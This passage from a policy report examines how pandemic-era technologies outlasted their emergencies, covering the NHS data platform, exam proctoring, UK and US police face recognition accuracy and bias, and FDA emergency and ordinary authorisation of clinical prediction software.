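These limits differ in who would have had to cooperate to get round them. In Singapore before February 2021, the police needed only to use a power they already had. In Mainz they needed the health office's help. In Henan two officials gave the order and three people carried it out. To get a list of contacts from exposure notification, a government would have had to persuade Apple or Google to rewrite the software on millions of phones, and security researchers might well have noticed.

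Technical limits therefore gave the strongest protection, but only against uses that the designers had ruled out in advance. They also block good uses, which a law need not do. Singapore's parliament could allow police to use the data in a murder inquiry but not in a theft inquiry, a distinction that software storing no names can't make. Laws worked only if they covered the right system and officials agreed on their meaning. The promises failed in both Singapore and Western Australia because the people who made them hadn't changed the police's legal powers.

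### From the NHS data store to a permanent platform

In March 2020 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, set up the COVID-19 Data Store to track things like hospital beds, ventilators and staff sickness. Several technology companies helped, including the American data company Palantir, whose first contract cost £1. NHS England said it would close the store once the outbreak was contained.

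In December 2020 NHS England gave Palantir a two-year contract worth £23 million. The news site openDemocracy went to court, and in 2021 the government agreed not to extend Palantir's work beyond the pandemic without consulting the public. In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to build the Federated Data Platform, which hospitals use to manage waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. A separate contract paid Palantir about £25 million to move existing work to the new platform.

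The platform is legally a new system with its own tender, so NHS England can say it didn't simply keep the emergency one. But the company had spent three years learning how the health service's data fits together, and hospital staff had learned to use its software, which must have given it an advantage over its competitors.

NHS England mostly evaluated hospital pilots beforehand. It reported a 28% fall in the inpatient waiting list at Chelsea and Westminster, a London trust that used Palantir's software to schedule operations. A before-and-after figure from one trust can't show how much of the fall came from the software, because a trust that volunteers for a pilot is often working on its waiting list in other ways too. The figure also covers only one tool, and the health service keeps adding others to the platform, including an AI system that drafts discharge documents, whose pilot the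 government announced in August 2025. A good result in scheduling operations doesn't show whether a language model will leave a drug out of a patient's notes.

If the contract runs its full length, Palantir will still be supplying the platform at the end of 2030, ten years after people might have expected the data store to close, as promised.

The pandemic also produced a strong argument for reusing data. In 2020 researchers at Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine built OpenSAFELY, which let them analyse the general practice records of more than 17 million adults in England within weeks. They measured how much age, deprivation, ethnicity and conditions such as diabetes raised the risk of dying from COVID-19, which doctors urgently needed to know. Few people would object to this reuse, even though patients had given the information to their doctors for their own treatment.

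Researchers using OpenSAFELY write their code on dummy data. The system then runs it where the real records are held, so the researchers don't receive them, and a public log shows what each project ran. In 2025 the government allowed research on diseases besides COVID-19. OpenSAFELY is also an emergency system that was kept and given new purposes, but outsiders can see each new use, so it doesn't fit Koops's definition of function creep well.

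### Automated exam proctoring

When universities closed their exam halls in 2020, many bought software that watches students through their webcams. It flags signs of possible cheating, such as a student looking away from the screen or a second face or voice in the room, and staff are supposed to review the recording. Some universities had already used such software for distance courses. They extended it to all their students within weeks, which left no time to test how well it detected cheating.

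In a test published in 2021, researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands had thirty students sit an exam under Proctorio, one of the best-known proctoring products, and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. Six cheaters are too few to estimate the software's sensitivity precisely, but a product that caught half of all cheaters would miss all six in only about one in 64 such tests.

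False alerts were also a problem. When California held its bar exam remotely in October 2020, the software flagged more than 3,000 of roughly 9,000 candidates. The state bar cleared the great majority after review, but such reviews often didn't happen. In May 2021 the proctoring company ProctorU stopped selling its fully automated service and said that university staff had looked at only about 11% of the sessions its software had flagged.

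Robin Pocornie, a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that the software often failed to detect her face because of her dark skin, and that she had to shine a lamp on herself during exams. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found no proof that the software had discriminated against her, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint. The university had relied largely on the supplier's assurances when it bought the software.

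Universities still use proctoring software in 2026, mainly for distance courses, but some large exam bodies have moved away from remote exams. ACCA, a global accountancy body that introduced them during the pandemic, announced that it would end them in March 2026 except in special circumstances, because AI had made cheating too hard to detect. The organisation behind the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, also decided to send most candidates back to test centres from August 2026. The exam bodies acted when they could no longer trust the results, although privacy campaigners had been asking for this since 2020.

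## Face recognition moved from trials and checkpoints to routine policing

Police in Britain and immigration officers in the United States now use face recognition in their daily work. British forces started with short trials of cameras on vans. The American officers adopted software that border staff use to check travellers. Officials in both countries cite good test results, but face recognition covers several kinds of search, and a result from one kind can be badly misleading about another.

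### How a face search works

A face recognition search starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which may come from a live camera, an officer's phone or a shop's CCTV. Software finds the face and turns it into a template, a list of numbers describing its features. It then compares this template with stored ones and gives each pair a comparison score for similarity. Pairs that score above a threshold count as possible matches, and a person then looks at the pictures and decides what to do.

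The number of photographs a face is compared with depends on the task. At a passport gate, the software checks a traveller's claimed identity by comparing their face with the one photograph in the passport. A live camera system in a shopping street compares each passer-by's face with a watchlist of perhaps several thousand people. A detective with a picture of a burglar may search every custody photograph in the country.

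Each comparison is another chance to make a mistake. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match among N stored faces is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 100 million, a passport gate would accept an impostor once in 100 million attempts. A camera with a watchlist of 10,000 would raise a false alert for about 1 passer-by in 10,000. A search of 19 million photographs would return a wrong match about one time in six, and a search of 1.2 billion would return 12 wrong matches on average. Raising the threshold reduces p but usually causes more missed matches.

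Real errors aren't independent, because some faces resemble many others. Faces in a crowd are also harder to match than posed ones, as in Tampa. A false alert from a street camera affects a passer-by, whereas a false match in a database search affects someone whose old custody photograph looks like the burglar, and who may have been nowhere near the crime.

### The 2023 test of live recognition

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that two police forces were using on the street. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how 405 volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras during five real deployments in the summer of 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most volunteers came from agencies that supply film extras, and some were police cadets. They scanned a barcode after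 each pass, so the testers knew who had walked by and when.

The testers then replayed the video through NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, using a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs. The list was more than ten times as long as any police watchlist had been, because with a realistic one the software would have made too few mistakes to measure.

At the default threshold of 0.6, NeoFace recognised volunteers on the watchlist in 89% of passes and raised a false alert in 0.30% of passes by volunteers who were not on it. Scaled down to a watchlist of 10,000, close to what London's Metropolitan Police had used, the false alert rate is about 1 in 6,000. For a list of 1,000, more typical of South Wales Police, it is about 1 in 60,000. Earlier versions had recognised only 72% and raised false alerts for about 1 person in 1,000.

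About 28,000 people walked past the cameras at Piccadilly Circus in seven hours. A false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 would mean four or five false alerts in a crowd that size. About two-thirds of all alerts would be correct if the crowd included ten wanted people, but only about one in six would be correct if it included just one.

False alerts were more common for some groups than others, and the size of the gap depended on the threshold. The table uses the software's original face-detection settings, which gave slightly lower recognition rates than the adjusted settings used for the 89% figure.

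| Threshold | Recognised | False alerts, 178,000 photographs | Asian, Black and White volunteers with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2, 4, 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4, 11, 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8, 22, 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, two-thirds of the volunteers with false alerts were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the passes. Mansfield judged the software equitable at 0.6 and above because the differences were not statistically significant, but only six people had false alerts at 0.6, too few to show that the groups fare equally. None of the six was White, although White volunteers made 45% of the passes, and the chance of this would be only about 3% if false alerts fell at random. That figure overstates the evidence of a difference, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the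 results.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) objected that the test had confirmed race and sex biases and left the police to choose settings that reduce them. At a setting of 0.64, the software gave no false alerts, so these did not differ by race or sex, but it missed one pass in five.

Conditions affected recognition about as much as demographics did. The recognition rate fell from 91% to 85% when the street was crowded, and on the busiest day it was 77% for people shorter than 170 cm, probably because taller people blocked the camera's view. All five days were sunny. The volunteers' watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old, while the police may be looking for someone they last photographed years ago.

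Mansfield also tested searches of a photograph database, including searches with pictures from an officer's phone. The right person came top of the list every time. The police summary, the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, therefore reports no demographic variation in these uses. But the testers set no threshold, so the software always returned a list, and they counted only whether the right person was on it. If the wanted person isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. The pictures were also good, because the photographers usually retook blurred ones. Mansfield warned that searches with poorer images might be less accurate.

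### What British forces use now

British police use different products for different searches, and the laboratory has tested the main ones. The police don't always disclose the setting.

| Software | Police use | Test published | Threshold in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC NeoFace | Live cameras in London and South Wales | 2023 | 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police |
| Corsight Apollo 4 | Live cameras of some other forces | 2026 | 55 in some deployments |
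| Cognitec FaceVACS | Search of the Police National Database | 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Idemia | New national search service | 2025 | Not announced |

Essex Police began using Corsight's software on the street in 2024, almost two years before the results in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 89% of passes by people on the watchlist and raised a false alert for about 1 person in 5,700, with a watchlist of 18,000. (Each company has its own scale for scores, so Corsight's 55 is not comparable with NEC's 0.6.) At a threshold of 50, false alert rates differed significantly between groups. The rate for the worst-affected group exceeded 1 in 1,000, the limit that national police guidance suggests for most deployments.

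The laboratory reused its 2022 video for this test, which makes the products easy to compare but adds no evidence about rain, darkness or winter clothes. The laboratory lengthened the watchlist from 10,000 to 18,000, which it considered closer to what police forces might use. At the same threshold, the longer list would produce nearly twice as many false alerts.

The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's software mainly for database searches. According to the laboratory (2025), officers may also use the software to identify someone from a phone picture while that person waits in front of them.

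### Bias in the national database search

The Police National Database combines records from every British force and holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police added face search in 2013 and now run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). That is about 300,000 a year, compared with a little over half a million in total from 2018 to 2024. Use varies greatly between forces. In 2023–24 the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches and South Wales Police 1,727, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner.

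In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, a test of the Cognitec software behind these searches. The false match columns give the share of searches for people not in the database that returned someone else with a score above the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, White | Asian | Black | Black women |
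|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a picture of a Black woman produced a false match almost 100 times as often as one of a White woman. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 87% of Black subjects compared with 98% of Asian subjects. No threshold in the test removed both problems.

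The Home Office said the bias occurred in "a limited set of circumstances". It won't disclose which threshold the police use, but says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that threshold. In the test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences in false matches were large.

The real database is also about 105 times as big as the test set of 180,000 photographs. At the same threshold, a false match rate of 0.2% could rise to as much as 20%. It would probably rise less, because a few people with easily confused faces account for many of the errors. But real searches almost certainly return a wrong person more often than the published rates suggest.

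Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for a match. The share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the police chiefs' council reversed the change a month later.

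Whether this was a bad decision depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, so a drop from 56% to 14% suggests that many of the missing leads were wrong people. But CCTV pictures are worse than the test photographs, so correct matches also score lower and a higher threshold would remove more of them. The police could have found out by checking how many of the extra leads under the old setting identified the right person. Complaints about the number of leads don't show this, because that number includes false leads.

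The data protection regulator said that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before publication, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The APCC, the association of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded in a 2025 statement that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

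The Home Office replied that trained staff and an investigating officer review every possible match, and that nobody may act on a match alone. It also said it had bought a new algorithm, which it could run at settings with no significant differences between groups. It planned to test the new algorithm operationally in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to examine the use of the old algorithm. According to the police documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

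### From vans to fixed cameras

South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police ran trials of live face recognition in the late 2010s. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the South Wales deployments were unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court did not rule out the technology, and the forces rewrote their policies and kept using it. Because parliament had passed no law on face recognition, they relied on common-law powers and data protection law.

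In August 2025 the government announced ten vans for seven more forces, and in January 2026 it said it would increase the number to 50. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police started a pilot in Croydon, in south London, with cameras fixed to street furniture instead of a van. Police said they would switch on recognition only while officers were there to respond. Because the cameras are already in place, another deployment takes little more than the officers' time. As with the Olympic cameras in Athens, a rule about when to use the equipment matters more once the equipment is permanently installed.

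By the start of November 2026, the government was using live facial recognition in Croydon and Westminster as part of a campaign against knife crime, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026). Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, had already brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police after the cameras wrongly identified him. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

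On 4 November the government published its plans for a law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for the police and other public bodies, and a new independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The rules would come in a Police Reform Bill covering England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

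William Webster, who oversees police biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks who will decide whether a particular application works and is acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge. He had seen police forces run live recognition in different ways. He also expects it to spread to existing camera networks, body-worn cameras and drones, for which street tests from 2022 would be poor evidence. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to present the bill, so use is expanding well before the law is in place.

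### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use to identify people on the street. It went into operation on 20 May 2025. An officer photographs someone's face or fingerprints, and the app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which checks people at the border. CBP's software searches government records and returns possible matches with biographical details.

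The face search grew out of a system for checking travellers. Before a flight, CBP collects passport and visa photographs of the people on the passenger list, and a camera at the gate compares each passenger with that small set. The passenger stands still in good light, and an officer can easily correct a mistake by checking the passport. A person scanned on the street may be struggling, looking away or without documents. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Even if each scan searches only part of them, an error rate measured at a departure gate is almost no guide to the app's accuracy on the street.

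The best-known misidentification came out in court testimony about an immigration raid in Oregon in October 2025. The news site 404 Media reported that an officer had scanned a handcuffed woman twice and the app returned two different names, both wrong. By early 2026 ICE had used the app about 100,000 times, according to a timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. ICE has not published an error rate, and one known case isn't enough to estimate it.

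Errors do more harm if officers trust the app over other evidence. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had told the committee that the agency treats a match as definitive and that an officer may disregard a birth certificate showing American citizenship. British police must, at least on paper, treat a match as a lead to check.

In the January 2026 version of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) AI inventory, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) classed the face recognition app *Mobile Fortify* as deployed and high-impact. Eight months after deployment, ICE still listed pre-deployment testing as "in-progress". The impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safes and appeal process were also unfinished. ICE stated that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection (CBP).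 CBP may have tested them, but a test of border checks would not cover ICE's use. According to a coalition letter from the privacy group EPIC (2025), ICE had made no privacy impact assessment specific to the app.

Federal rules required agencies to stop high-impact uses that lacked these safeguards by 3 April 2026. DHS did not update its inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had by then generally filled in the missing sections for high-impact systems. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening with those systems between April and July. A completed entry shows that an agency reports having done an assessment, but outsiders would need the assessment itself to judge whether anyone had tested the app on people in the street.

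Illinois and Chicago included the app in a lawsuit over federal immigration operations in January 2026. CBP had already expanded the pool of potential users in November 2025 by releasing a related app, Mobile Identify, for local police who help enforce immigration law. After a scan, Mobile Identify displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An officer who gets an instruction instead of a set of photographs cannot compare the faces to check the match before acting on it.

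*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ICE planned to give a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand agencies. Some local police already had access to one (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). A system first used on passengers at airport gates may soon be available to police during ordinary traffic stops.

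### Does the evidence come from the same use?

The British government's main argument for face recognition is that it catches criminals. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that it catches thousands of dangerous ones a year. The strongest figures come from live cameras in London, where the Metropolitan Police counted 962 arrests and 10 false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. These figures come from actual use, at the settings the police chose, and are better than the laboratory's results suggested. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people, which is again too few cases to measure the bias but gives no reason to dismiss it. The arrest figure doesn't show how many of those people the police would have found anyway.

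None of this supports the national database search, which uses different software, a much larger set of photographs and a match threshold that the police won't disclose. That search has also become more accurate. Wilding and Boffey report that, after an upgrade in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false matches for women than for men.

Officials rely most heavily on human review, but the laboratory left it out of its tests. Experts told the UK Parliament that in such searches the software only proposes candidates and a person makes the identification. In a 2015 experiment by the psychologist David White and colleagues, untrained students picking a face from such lists were wrong more than half the time, and passport officers who used the software at work did no better. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. Training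 therefore seems to help, but a reviewer can't be expected to remove a bias as large as the one found in the Cognitec test. The software selects people who look alike, so its mistakes are the hardest for a person to spot.

NEC is CBP's supplier for Mobile Fortify, and its software did well in the British tests. In the test most like the American use, the software searched a database using pictures taken on officers' phones and ranked the right person first every time. But the volunteers had posed for sharp photographs, all of them were in the database, and that database was several thousand times smaller than the one the app searches. To find out how the app performs, DHS would have to test it with pictures that officers take on the street, including pictures of people whose faces are not in its records.

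## Medical approvals tied to a stated use

Eight months after ICE officers started using Mobile Fortify, the agency still listed its pre-deployment testing as unfinished. By contrast, before a company can sell most medical devices that carry more than a low risk in the US, it must state what the device is for and give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence for that use. Software can count as a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat patients.

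### What the maker has to state

A device's intended use is its general purpose, such as warning staff that a patient's circulation may fail. Its indications for use add the condition, the patients and often the place, for example adults in intensive care. The FDA determines the intended use mainly from the maker's claims, including advertising and what sales staff tell customers. A company therefore can't avoid review by putting an ambitious claim in a brochure instead of on the label.

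Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

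The FDA sets extra rules for some kinds of device, including software that predicts heart and circulation problems. The maker must test the software on an independent dataset, use clinical data that represent the intended patients, and assess whether users might misread the output. The label must give the expected performance for all intended patients and environments and describe the patients in the test. These rules, which Innolitics reproduces with one of the FDA's clearance letters, cover many of the conditions a test result depends on. They don't cover the period of use, since a clearance normally has no end date.

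A device maker must apply again if it makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker first decides whether a change meets this threshold, and the FDA may later disagree.

### The emergency standard

In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a device that it has neither cleared nor approved. According to ECRI's *EUAs for Medical Devices Not Terminated*, the health secretary first determines that an emergency exists and then declares that it justifies such authorisations. The FDA can then issue an emergency use authorisation (EUA) for an individual product if no adequate approved alternative is available. It needs only a reasonable belief, based on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

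In May 2020 the FDA (2020) authorised CLEWICU, software from the Israeli company CLEW Medical. It uses intensive care patients' records to predict who will need a breathing tube, or drugs to support their circulation, within eight hours. The FDA waived its quality rules for manufacturing but required CLEW to report harm to patients and to get the agency's agreement before changing the software or its label. Hospitals had to train their staff and keep records of use. Advertisements could not suggest that the product was safe or effective.

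Although the FDA authorised the CLEWICU software for treating COVID-19, hospitals could use it on any adult in intensive care during the emergency. The FDA thought it unworkable to make staff limit its use to patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19. But four months later, the FDA (2020) authorised a similar product, Dascena's COViage, for patients with confirmed COVID-19.

### One product under three decisions

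CLEW had trained its models on patients at two University of Massachusetts hospitals from 2006 to 2017, and tested them on patients at two WakeMed hospitals from December 2019 to March 2020. Neither group included anyone with COVID-19, according to the FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020). The respiratory model flagged 54% of the patients who later needed a breathing tube, and about 1 in 21 of its alerts was correct.

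Those are corrected figures. When the FDA authorised the software, MedTech Dive reported a precision of 5.5%, while the June fact sheet gives 4.7%. In between, CLEW found mistakes in its validation tables, and Bram Zuckerman, the FDA's director of cardiovascular devices, accepted the corrected tables.

CLEW had already applied for ordinary clearance on 18 March 2020, ten weeks before the emergency authorisation, and the FDA granted that clearance on 9 January 2021. In January 2024 the FDA (2024) cleared a version that used fewer types of patient data, and allowed its use in more parts of the hospital.

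| | Emergency authorisation, 2020 | Clearance, 2021 | Clearance, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | May be effective | Equivalent to a product on sale | Equivalent to the 2021 version |
| Place of use | Intensive care | Intensive care | All critical care areas |
| Predictions | Respiratory failure, unstable circulation | Unstable circulation, low risk | Unstable circulation, low risk |
| Test data | Two WakeMed hospitals | Two WakeMed hospitals, longer period | Two older datasets |
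| Sensitivity, unstable circulation | 57% | 61% | 63% and 69% |
| Precision, unstable circulation | 18.5% | 22% | 12% and 10% |

The legal standards for the first two decisions differ much more than the evidence does. In both cases CLEW ran its models on old records from the same two hospitals and checked whether staff could use the software without dangerous mistakes. Fifteen doctors and nurses took part in the usability test for the 2021 clearance. Neither decision was based on evidence that patients did better when their doctors had the software. The data for the 2021 clearance ran to the end of June 2020, so they probably included some people with COVID-19, but CLEW's published summary has no separate results for them.

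Ordinary clearance restored the quality rules that the FDA had waived. It did not cover the respiratory prediction, the one most obviously connected with COVID-19. CLEW's summary does not explain the omission, but a model whose alerts are wrong 20 times out of 21 would have been hard to defend once the emergency standard no longer applied.

The 2024 change of location followed requests from hospitals that had installed CLEWICU in intensive care and wanted to use it in other critical care areas, such as the emergency department's resuscitation area and the unit where patients wake up after surgery. CLEW argued that this would not affect safety or effectiveness because the software runs on a networked server, staff in all these areas should have similar training, and installation would be the same.

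Both 2024 test datasets came from intensive care, so they can't show how the software performs in a recovery unit, where most patients may be getting better. In one dataset, the published sensitivity, precision and false positive rate imply that about 2% of cases were real events. If real events were half as common in a recovery unit, precision would drop from 10% to about 5%, even with the same sensitivity and false positive rate.

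The FDA's decision is defensible, because the software only advises staff who are already watching these patients closely, and a patient may pass through several of these areas in a day. But the FDA's own rules call for data that represent the intended patients, and a few hundred recovery-unit records would have been easy to add. The predicate system also makes each step look small. The FDA compared the 2021 version with an Edwards Lifesciences product that predicts low blood pressure, then compared the 2024 version with the 2021 one. Koops's concern about gradual change applies here, although the FDA publishes every step.

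### Leaving the emergency

Ropes & Gray's *Closer to Normalcy* (2023) reports that the FDA published two plans in March 2023 for returning pandemic devices to ordinary rules. One covers devices with emergency authorisations, and the other covers devices that makers could sell or modify under relaxed enforcement, such as patient monitors adapted for home use. Both plans allow 180 days for the transition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

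For devices under relaxed enforcement, the 180 days began when the public health emergency expired on 11 May 2023. Makers first had to resume reporting harm to patients. After 90 days they had to register their businesses and list their devices with the FDA, and by early November they had to have an ordinary application under review or stop distributing the devices.

Emergency authorisations didn't end with the public health emergency, because they depend on separate declarations by the health secretary, which stayed in force for another three years. On 29 June 2026 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that circumstances no longer justified the declarations for devices, and these will end on 26 December 2026, according to the FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)*. Kennedy said the decision showed that "emergency authorities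 are temporary and targeted", Respiratory Therapy reports. When the declarations end, the device authorisations will have had a legal basis for more than six and a half years.

A maker with an emergency authorisation can either apply for ordinary authorisation during the notice period or stop distributing the product when the declaration ends. If the FDA has accepted the application for review by that date, the maker can keep selling the product while it waits for a decision. Acceptance means only that the application is complete enough to review, so a device can stay on sale for months on the evidence used for its emergency authorisation, though the FDA can later refuse the application. The FDA also said it generally didn't intend to object if customers kept using many of the devices they already had, with labelling conditions for some.

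The FDA doesn't appear to have published figures on how many products have taken each route. Aptitude Medical Systems got ordinary clearance for a new version of its COVID-19 test in September 2026, according to the company's *Aptitude Announces FDA 510(k) Clearance of Next-Generation Metrix® COVID Test* (2026). In 2025 the FDA withdrew four authorisations for COVID-19 tests at the request of Pfizer and two other holders, according to the agency's *Revocation of Four Authorizations of Emergency Use of In Vitro Diagnostic Devices* (2025).

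Cue Health, by contrast, lost its authorisations because it had changed its two tests without permission in ways that made them less reliable, according to Deswal (2024) in *FDA revokes EUA for Cue Health's Covid-19 tests*. The FDA can revoke an emergency authorisation when a product no longer meets the criteria, or to protect public health, according to JD Supra, so it didn't need to show that the altered tests had harmed anyone.

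### Use outside the label

The FDA regulates what companies sell and what they claim, but American law lets doctors use a legally marketed device on their own patients for purposes not on its label, a practice known as off-label use. Before 2024, a hospital with CLEWICU could probably have used it to monitor recovery patients, although CLEW couldn't have advertised it for that.

Off-label use has benefits. Makers often don't test devices on children or people with rare diseases, and a doctor may have good reason to think a device will help them anyway. The drawback is that nobody has to record how well off-label use works. A doctor who tries a device on one patient can watch that patient, but a hospital that turns on software in a new ward may apply it to thousands of people whose doctors didn't choose it.

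Other hospital software has no approved use for doctors to depart from. The Epic Deterioration Index predicts which patients will get worse, for instance by needing intensive care, and scores each from 0 to 100. Epic supplies it as part of its records software, and the FDA had not reviewed it when the pandemic began. More than 100 American hospitals had the index, and many used it in 2020 to help decide which COVID-19 patients needed closer attention, before anyone had independently tested it on patients with the disease.

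Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan then tested it on 392 hospital stays by COVID-19 patients between March and May 2020. In 103 of these, the patient went to intensive care, needed a ventilator or died. The AUC was 0.79, which is decent for a model built before the disease existed. At a threshold of 68.8, the index flagged 14% of the patients. Of those, 74% deteriorated, typically a day after the score first reached that level, but the index missed 61% of all the patients who deteriorated.

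A doctor could therefore take a high score seriously but couldn't rely on a moderate one to rule out danger. About 90% of the small group of patients whose scores stayed below 37.9 for their first 48 hours avoided deterioration, so a hospital short of beds might have used a low score to help decide whom to move to a quieter ward.

Later evidence suggests the Epic index wasn't the best choice even for ordinary patients. In 2024 Dana Edelson and colleagues compared six early warning scores on 362,926 patient encounters at seven Yale hospitals. The Epic index had an AUC of 0.81. NEWS, a simple score that nurses can add up from pulse, breathing and a few other signs, reached 0.83, and the best AI model reached 0.90. An FDA review would have required Epic to publish the index's intended use and some test results for hospitals to compare, though it might not have kept the index off the market.

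Such tools escaped review partly because of a 2016 law. Under that law, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, provided that the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In 2022 the FDA published guidance that classifies software as a device if it gives time-critical alerts, such as sepsis warnings. The FDA first authorised an AI sepsis tool in April 2024, six years after Epic released its sepsis model. In the meantime, hospitals had adopted Epic's tools through their existing software contracts.

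The comparison with CLEWICU counts against the view that emergency authorisation is too lax. Both products predicted deterioration in COVID-19 patients using models built on data from other patients. CLEW had to disclose this to doctors in a fact sheet, along with the model's poor precision. Epic had no such duty to the FDA, so doctors who wanted to know how its index performed on COVID-19 patients had to wait for the Michigan researchers' results.

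### Changes approved in advance

Machine learning models often improve when their makers retrain them, and a full application for every new version would delay those improvements. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without applying again.

The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Under the guidance, a device's maker should describe the changes it plans, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan can't authorise a new purpose.

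CLEW's 2024 clearance includes a plan of this kind. The company may retrain its models for hospitals that collect fewer types of data or collect them less often, and may use new datasets to improve performance. It must keep training and test data separate and validate each new model on patients from at least three geographically diverse sites, with no site supplying more than half of the data. The model that predicts unstable circulation must catch at least 60% of events with a precision of at least 10%. The user interface and the criteria for raising an alert must stay the same.

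These terms are fairly strong because they commit the company to a test before it knows the result, a commitment the French camera law lacked. If a retrained model fails the test, CLEW can't release it under the plan.

CLEW will adjust the 10% minimum for precision according to how common the event is in the test data. This is statistically fair, since a good model shouldn't fail merely because the test hospitals had few emergencies. But a nurse still has to answer the false alerts. If the minimum were lowered to 5%, a model could pass while giving that nurse 19 false alerts for every correct one, compared with 9 at 10%.

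A plan also applies only to changes that the maker chooses to make. If a new disease fills a hospital's beds, the software has not changed, so the maker has nothing to submit, even though the earlier test results may no longer apply. The maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, but a gradual rise in false alerts will seldom show up in those reports. A plan could address this by treating certain changes in the patients or the alert rate as re-evaluation triggers, which are changes defined in advance that require a new test before use continues.

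### Utah's staged permits

Utah ties some medical AI to a stated use in another way. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company for a limited time if the company accepts conditions on what it does. The first prescribing pilot under this system lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit disorder (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The agreement runs for 12 months (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

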